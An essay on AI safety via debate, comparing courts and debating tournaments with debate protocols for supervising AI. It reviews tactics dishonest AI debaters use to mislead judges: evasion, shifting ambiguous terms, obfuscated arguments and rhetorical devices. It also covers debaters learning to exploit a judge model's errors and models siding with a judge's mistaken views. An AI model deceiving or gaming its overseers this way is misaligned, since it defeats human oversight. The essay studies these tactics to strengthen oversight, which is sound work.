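Part of the case for competitive debate is that it exposes people to both sides. The surveys by Schwardmann and colleagues partly support this, since debaters learned opposing arguments and political disagreement shrank. An adjudicator hears the same arguments without having to defend an assigned side, so she may benefit more than the debaters do, but the surveys did not test this. Debaters also practise rebuttal, which the voting audiences seem to have rewarded.

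A policy debate season offers a further safeguard because many opponents examine the same evidence. Suppose each opposing team has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a misleading quotation. A team that uses the quotation once will probably avoid being caught, but over ten debates with different opponents, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 89 per cent. If teams share what they learn, continuing to use the quotation will hurt the team. Trials usually have no equivalent, although an expert who testifies often may face lawyers who have read his earlier testimony. This advantage of debate is plausible, but it depends on teams looking for flaws instead of responding with a contrary quotation.

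The strongest objection is that refuting a claim often takes longer than making it. Suppose a team uses an eight-minute speech to make 24 false claims of 20 seconds each, and each takes 40 seconds to refute. Opponents with eight minutes can answer only 12. A judge who treats unanswered claims as conceded will accept the other 12, even if the opponents answered perfectly. The opponents would choose the most damaging claims to answer, so the harm depends on whether the remaining 12 are enough to win. British Parliamentary adjudicators have some protection, because they should ignore the number of arguments and may reject a wildly implausible one even if nobody answered it. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no such instructions, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed their views more.

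Checks on sources are also weak. The National Speech & Debate Association, which runs a national school tournament in the US, makes debaters responsible for the validity of the evidence they introduce. But a judge usually hears only the extract a team has chosen, and may not learn that the next paragraph of the source qualifies it unless the opponents have read that paragraph. In British Parliamentary debate, nobody can look anything up. A speaker who misremembers a statistic probably won't be caught unless an opponent knows the right figure, and even then the adjudicator may have to decide which of them sounds more plausible.

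## Where courts and tournaments resemble AI debate and where they do not

A team in a timed debate can win by making more false claims than its opponents have time to refute. Irving and colleagues designed AI debate so that this tactic should fail, because a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's claims. This difference affects how far evidence from tournaments applies to AI debate.

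### The argument for honesty

A debater gains only by winning. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, a debater that lies will usually lose to an equally capable opponent that exposes the lie. Over many debates, both should therefore learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and to look for details the other has missed. The argument for expecting this depends largely on the debaters narrowing a long dispute to a single step.

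A false conclusion has to rest on at least one false claim or faulty inference. The opponent challenges that step, and the liar has to support it with smaller claims, at least one of which must also be faulty. The opponent challenges that one in turn, and so on until the judge can check the disputed step herself.

Irving and colleagues illustrate narrowing by counting primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. In a small version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19. It says 11 for 1 to 32, which is correct, and 8 for 33 to 64, which is one too many. The opponent picks the half with the false count, and the dishonest debater must split that half in the same way.

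| Disputed range | Actual number of primes | Dishonest debater's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 |
| 57–64 | 2 | 3 |
| 57–60 | 1 | 2 |
| 57–58 | 0 | 1 |
| 57 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and see that 57 is 3 × 19. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 splits. A debater that gave the correct total could answer every challenge truthfully.

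Irving and colleagues also prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single adviser's proof can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising AI should instead centre on what models can learn.

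The opponent in the example also has to know which half contains the false figure. It can find out by counting, but on harder problems both debaters may be unable to locate the error.

### Differences that matter

The last column of this table shows whether the human record is likely to make AI debate look worse than it is (too pessimistic) or better (too optimistic).

| Feature | Courts and tournaments | AI debate | The human record is probably |
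|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of side | A client's interests or a draw decides | Each debater can choose its answer | Too pessimistic |
| Equality of advocates | Skill and money often differ | One model can play both sides | Slightly too pessimistic |
| Knowledge | Each side has private information | The two sides can share nearly everything | Too pessimistic |
| Outside evidence | Courts can compel disclosure, but tournaments can't | Debaters show what they already have | Too optimistic about facts outside the debate |
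| Penalties for lying | Criminal law, professional discipline, reputation | Losing the debate | Wrong in either direction |
| Length | The judge weighs many issues | The dispute narrows to one step | Too pessimistic where narrowing works |
| Other aims | Protecting the accused, ending disputes | Mainly accuracy | Too pessimistic |
| Testing the judge | Jurors rarely learn whether they were right | Designers can use questions with known answers | Too pessimistic |
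| Practice against the judge | A lawyer usually meets a jury once | Training can repeat against one judge many times | Too optimistic |

Unlike a defence lawyer or a debating team, an AI debater that is free to choose its answer can argue for the one it knows is right, even if its opponent does the same. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters tend to believe the side they are assigned, and free choice should reduce this tendency. But fixed sides ensure that somebody argues for an unpopular answer. Without them, if a judge firmly believes something false, both AI debaters may do best by agreeing with her. Irving and colleagues have a related worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Experimenters often assign one AI debater the wrong answer, which makes their results more comparable with trials.

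Using one model for both sides removes the differences in lawyers' pay and preparation that affected murder defendants in Philadelphia. But in an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, Christiano doubted that this was a large advantage, because a model may argue one side of a question better than the other. Speaking order can also favour one side, as it did at the debating tournaments. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, holding the debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in the board game Go.

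In the same discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why companies don't already choose between suppliers by having them debate. One answer was that each supplier has private information, so a rival can't refute a lie about how it makes its product. Similarly, the subpostmasters could not refute the Post Office without Horizon's fault records. Two copies of an AI model can start with the same information, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations. But one debater could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result if its opponent had no time to repeat the calculation.

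Sharing information does not help if neither debater has the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A court can order a company to hand over its records or make a witness testify, and access to such records eventually exposed the faults in Horizon. Two AI debaters arguing about a company's accounts cannot demand evidence unless somebody gives them that power. This limit matters less when they debate a computer program or a mathematical proof, because they can show the judge any part of it. They also can't forge the part they show, which meets one of the economic models' conditions for useful disclosure.

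Conscience and fear of punishment keep some human advocates from lying. Irving and colleagues expect people to be more inclined to tell the truth than AI debaters. But designers can make a debater lose whenever it is caught lying, whereas courts often let a conviction stand after finding misconduct. How well this rule deters lying depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose an unexposed lie would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Lying then improves its overall chance of winning if the chance of exposure is below 29 per cent. For a losing debater whose chance would rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the threshold is 67 per cent. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores might discourage such gambles, since a simple win or loss gives the losing side little reason for caution.

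Narrowing the debate helps most when a conclusion depends on a chain of steps. It is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, as in a circumstantial criminal case, because each piece is open to doubt on its own. Irving and colleagues would require debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Dai objected that even an honest debater with limited time will be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others, so an opponent can study half the points twice as hard and attack the worst overstatement. A judge may also remain convinced by an emotional point after the opponent has refuted a different one.

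Courts accept some errors to protect the accused, so a court's error rate partly reflects a choice that the designers of AI debate do not have to make.

Designers can also measure how accurate a judge is by giving her debates about questions with known answers. They can teach her to avoid common mistakes, combine several judges' votes, and find out which subjects she judges too poorly to be given. Researchers have begun such tests, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges have been more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The main limitation is that people will want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, and a judge who does well on physics puzzles may do badly on those.

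The most worrying difference is how much practice AI debaters can have against the same judge. Suppose that a certain phrase makes a judge 2 percentage points more likely to accept a false answer. A lawyer who tried 100 cases with the phrase and 100 without it could not detect the effect, because luck alone would typically change the difference between the two win rates by about 7 points. After a million debates of each kind, luck would change it by only about 0.07 points, so training could reliably reinforce the phrase. People's time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human judgements and using it to judge most debates. The debaters could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes as well.

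An opponent with the same training could learn to warn the judge about such tricks. Dai replied that this works only if the opponent recognises the trick and persuades the judge in time, and Christiano said he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". Irving and colleagues also describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against older versions of the debaters might prevent this.

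### Borrowing the rules of evidence

Irving thought designers could improve on many human debates, partly because lawyers write the rules for legal debates. Some people interested in AI debate instead see these rules as a resource, since lawyers have long experience with arguments that mislead juries.

The stated purpose of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in American federal courts, is "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and courts generally admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by a risk such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time. Other rules restrict the use of statements made outside court, a witness's past convictions or religious beliefs,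 and a person's character as proof of how he behaved on a particular occasion.

Designers could train AI debaters not to make the corresponding kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them. Jury research gives some support for removing such arguments, because telling jurors to disregard a defendant's insurance sometimes increased the damages they awarded.

Critics question whether changes to the rules of evidence have made courts better at finding the truth. The rules may have changed to suit other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about which evidence misleads. Defenders reply that the legal system pursues those purposes mostly through other rules, such as time limits on lawsuits and the standard of proof. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the rule protecting a client's conversations with a lawyer, but note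 that courts interpret these narrowly.

Defenders of the rules of evidence are probably right about what most of the rules are for, but this does not show that the rules work. Courts seldom learn which verdicts were wrong, so they have had little chance to find out which exclusions improve accuracy. The reasons for some rules also may not apply to AI debate. Courts distrust statements made outside court largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, but a ban on quoting absent authors would remove much of an AI debater's evidence. Designers of AI debates can at least test each rule by running debates with and without it on questions with known answers.

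### Human experiments with AI debate rules

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe tests of the proposal with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. The debaters understood a physics puzzle well, but the judge found it confusing. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most 10 minutes' reading.

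The early debates, in which debaters exchanged short messages freely, did not work reliably even with intelligent judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. They also framed the problem misleadingly and then made claims that were each true. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

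The researchers therefore narrowed the debate with each round. Each debater made an argument of two to four short claims, and the opponent objected to particular ones. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words instead.

In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water need not spill over, because the total displaced by the ice and air together need not increase. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but they don't displace more. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step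 the opponent attacked.

To prevent this, the researchers let a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The debater can later ask the copy what "the iceberg" meant, and the copy has no record of which part of the argument is under attack. If the copy consistently gives one meaning, the debater can attack the part that is false under that meaning, and if its answers differ, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. Courts can't do this, because a witness under cross-examination has heard the earlier questions and can often guess what the lawyer wants. People can't copy themselves, so the researchers devised substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers questions without having heard the rest of the debate.

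This form of cross-examination could also harm honest debaters. The rules allow a debater to repeat a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If a copy of an honest debater gives a misleading answer 5 per cent of the time, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. The honest debater would then need an opportunity to explain that answer, much as a witness does in re-examination.

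These experiments are good evidence that such tactics exist, but they do not show how common or effective the tactics are. The researchers mostly tested the rules among themselves and changed them whenever they found a problem, so the debates do not give a reliable accuracy rate.

### Arguments too large to check

In a follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report a problem they could not solve. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that neither side can locate the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is false. They call this an obfuscated argument.

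They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can split the claim in two by saying that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to know which. The opponent could find the false half by counting in the example of the primes up to 64, but here narrowing the range only leaves a smaller one that the debaters still can't check.

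The judge can't reliably find the flaw in a long argument by checking a few steps. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and she checks ten at random, she will miss it 99 per cent of the time. She can't reject every long argument either, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step being right.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA-2048 argument would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They worried more that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones. They also think experts can be justifiably confident of many answers without being able to write out an argument whose every step a layperson could check. An expert may rely on experience that is hard to break down into such steps, so a rule that rewards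 only checkable arguments would sometimes make her lose to a dishonest opponent.

### The prover-estimator protocol

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the debaters different tasks. The prover states an answer and divides its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find a false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

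The prover starts with a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator thinks the prover's answer is likely. The prover can earn more by correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains this way. Suppose an argument has 100 claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give every claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, and if so, the estimator's probability is only one percentage point too low and the prover gains very little. Similarly, a code reviewer can say that a long program probably contains a mistake, and ask for more tests, without having found the mistake.

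An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε,

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. With 90 studies, 60 support the drug, and at least 15 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a chance ε of being wrong, 60ε of them are wrong on average, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 60ε / 15, or 4ε. This argument therefore has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, so even a 1 per cent chance of error in each step gives no useful guarantee.

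If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and it resembles placing a heavy burden of proof on the prover. An honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, which excludes experts who rely on experience they can't break down into such claims. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average across questions, not for each one. The proven limit on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with every extra claim in a round. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects that error.

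*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. If the second debater shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks a claim at random, using probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose a conclusion counts as true if most published papers support it. If a debater says two-thirds of them do when there is no majority, it must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A random pick from the two-thirds then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. If the dispute narrows through three such levels, the chance of exposing the lie is at least 1 in 64, so about 200 repetitions would expose it at least 96 per cent of the time. A debater who says only 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion loses at once, because an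 error about one paper would overturn the majority.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgements, without access to how people reach them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be stable when they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That is plausible for many trials, but not for a fraud case that depends on tracing money correctly through 40 accounts. Both protocols also assume that a person judges the last small claim correctly. A case that rests on one witness is very stable in the mathematical sense, because the conclusion is no less certain than her testimony. But when the debate narrows to that testimony, the judge still has to decide whether she is lying, and people in Bond and DePaulo's data did this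 only slightly better than chance.

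## Trial-like experiments with AI advocates and lay judges

Several recent experiments have put ordinary people in a juror's position, with AI systems as the advocates. In the experiment most like a criminal trial, one AI debater accused the culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used these debates to test whether rhetorical devices could persuade a lay judge regardless of which debater was right.

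### Detective stories with known culprits

The cases came from four stories about minor mysteries. In one, a school's star quarterback vanishes before a big game because his mother, afraid he will get hurt, has locked him in the television room. The researchers chose as the innocent suspect the character whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most. Both debaters had the full story and had to keep to its facts. Each gave an account of events, then an accusation, then a rebuttal. The 369 participants, who had not read the stories, each read one debate and chose a suspect, earning an extra 50 cents if they were right.

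The researchers generated one plain debate per story, then rewrote one side's speeches using a device aimed at a known bias. The four devices were building the argument around information introduced early (anchoring), making the speeches longer, using logical fallacies such as misstating the opponent's case, and adding technical-sounding jargon. The researchers applied each device to each side in two versions, so every story had 16 altered debates and one plain one, making 68 in all. Because each device appeared on both the right and the wrong side, they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

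The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The shift is half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it uses a device and its chance when its opponent does. If only one of two otherwise evenly matched sides used a device, that side would win about 59 per cent of the time.

No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer speeches. Each device appeared in only a quarter of the altered debates, so the margin of error was about 11 points for each one alone, compared with about 6 for all of them together. An effect of about 9 points is therefore statistically significant only when the devices are combined. The differences between the devices were well within chance, so the results can't be used to rank them.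 The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so length may not explain all of their effect.

The researchers selected debates that were likely to show an effect. Six AI models judged each altered debate, which went into the experiment only if at least one model switched to the side using the device and none switched away. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version. In one debate that passed, jargon led all six models to accuse the wrong suspect, although five had been right about the plain version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already worked on an AI judge, not of typical jargon or padding. The screening does not invalidate the result, because the human participants had no part in it. A lawyer who rehearses before a mock jury selects arguments in a similar way, and so would a training process that rewards winning.

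The opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side used a device. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people even when an opponent can respond, but this opponent could respond to the accusation and not to the device. Nobody told the judge that a speaker had misstated the other's case. A capable opponent might reduce the effect, but the experiment did not test this.

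The overall result replicates Pennington and Hastie's finding that mock jurors' verdicts depended on the order of the evidence. The estimate for jargon is in the same direction as Cooper and colleagues' finding about technical experts with impressive credentials, but is too uncertain to count as a replication.

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could exist simply because two of the stories were easier. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the debating tournaments, where the last team to speak had an advantage. The two figures average about 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment cannot show whether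 debate helped.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the device may have protected them from it, or, since they answered this question after deciding, those who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Participants who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons, such as motive. This fits Hastie and Pennington's view that jurors give too much weight to a coherent story, although physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier cases.

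### Judges who already have an opinion

In the 1972 experiment by Thibaut and colleagues, hearing two advocates reduced the influence of an expectation of guilt, but Damaska objected that the case had no right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied prior beliefs using claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

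Each judge gave an initial answer, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds. The AI systems had reference sources and cited them. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Judges' beliefs | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
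| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't clearly show that debate helps one group more, because the difference between the groups was not significant in an analysis that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person. The sceptics also began almost as accurate as the others, so their general beliefs had barely reduced their accuracy on these claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate helps people with strong opinions than that it corrects mistaken opinions.

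Consultancy did badly because judges followed the consultant too readily. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of about half of their correct first answers, while one arguing for the right answer corrected about three-quarters of their mistakes. Overall, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time after hearing a right consultant and 37 per cent after a wrong one. On these figures, a consultant who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would leave judges more accurate than debate did, if they trusted that consultant as much. Courts face a similar choice between one appointed expert and two opposed ones.

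These results are more encouraging than those from research on opposing human experts, who made mock jurors doubt sound and flawed studies alike. One possible reason is that the judges could question the debaters, whereas the mock jurors only read a transcript.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) linked general beliefs more closely to the questions under debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. About half of the judges began with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one. Each judge chose a specific statement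 before and after the debate. Comparing the two choices keeps the researchers from mistaking prior knowledge for an effect of debate, and shows which errors debate corrects and which it introduces.

The experiments involved 507 people across five conditions. Among individual judges who answered the same question twice, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant gain. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This agrees with Rahman and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of 9 points has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The debate group also started below chance, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy to about 50 per cent and produced roughly half of the observed gain.

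The researchers also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the question they had answered before the debate. The difference was not significant, so it is uncertain whether debate corrected the general belief or only supplied one answer.

Debate did not consistently improve the accuracy of AI judges. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a wrong belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent. They had told it both to answer from an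 assigned perspective and to change its mind for good reasons, so this result may reflect how it follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. When these judges imitated the human participants and the debaters knew whom each judge was imitating, the judges' accuracy after debate was 78.5 per cent. Differences in the models' capabilities may explain some of the disagreement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on programming and logic tasks, an AI critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims.

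### Debaters who argue against their own views

Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025) tested whether AI debaters argue less well against their own views. They used four AI models and 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. To identify each model's view, they asked it the same question five times and then reworded it, and they dropped questions that any model answered inconsistently. The models then debated with another AI model as the judge.

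All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But a different AI model, comparing single arguments, rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions, since AI models often learn from similar material. About 85 per cent of the time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question, whichever debater argued for it.

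The advantage of sincerity matches a weak tendency that Schwardmann and colleagues found among human debaters. The experiment measured the AI debaters' views only beforehand, so it did not test whether they, like human debaters, come to believe the side they are assigned. It also could not measure accuracy, because the questions debated had no correct answers.

When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view if the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it. This supports the worry that two debaters who choose their own answers may both side with a mistaken judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. This matches the tournaments but not Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

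Roush and colleagues tested their AI system under conditions closer to a tournament, against policy cases written by people. An AI judge awarded it 8 of 10 debates when it proposed a policy and 9 of 10 when it opposed one. These results measure the system's debating skill, as a human team's record does.

### Juries as protection against exploited judges

Carro and colleagues report that *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) warns that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a varied jury could reduce this risk.

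By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of independent jurors resists a trick better than a single judge only if the trick fools fewer than half of people. A trick that fools 30 per cent of people wins over a majority of seven jurors 13 per cent of the time, but one that fools 60 per cent succeeds 71 per cent of the time. Training debaters against juries would therefore reward them for finding tricks that fool most people.

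Jurors who share the same weaknesses give even less protection. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three AI judges on whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. If K judges have the same error rate and their errors have correlation ρ, then by one statistical measure they are worth

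K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.75, and no panel with that correlation, however large, is worth more than 2.

Carro and colleagues simulated juries by combining their human judges' answers into small groups. After debate, a simple majority vote was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge at 90 per cent outweighs two at 40 per cent, raised this to 65.3 per cent. Individuals in the same data were right about 61 per cent of the time, so most of the accuracy came from the debate rather than the voting. Confidence was still informative, since judges who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time. Courts give every juror one equal vote, so confidence weighting has not been tested in research on real juries.

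Letting the human judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards. This is consistent with the evidence that discussion seldom overturns a jury's first majority.

On panels of AI judges, a majority can prevail without being right. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a unanimous verdict, these figures were 54 and 5 per cent. Requiring unanimity also reduced accuracy from 93 to 82 per cent in panels where most judges were told to hold the correct belief. Many human juries must also be unanimous, but the experiment cannot show whether the rule makes them less accurate too.

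Judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave way to the majority 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those alone in holding the wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for the judges' confidence. The evidence that judges moved towards the majority is clearer.

Discussion worked better in panels that mixed AI models and personal backgrounds. With seven judges, it raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, and judges in the minority now changed their answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right. This supports the case for varied juries, although the researchers changed the models and backgrounds together and cannot tell which mattered. The debaters had not trained against any of these panels, so the experiment did not test whether a varied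 jury can resist advocates who have learned its weaknesses.
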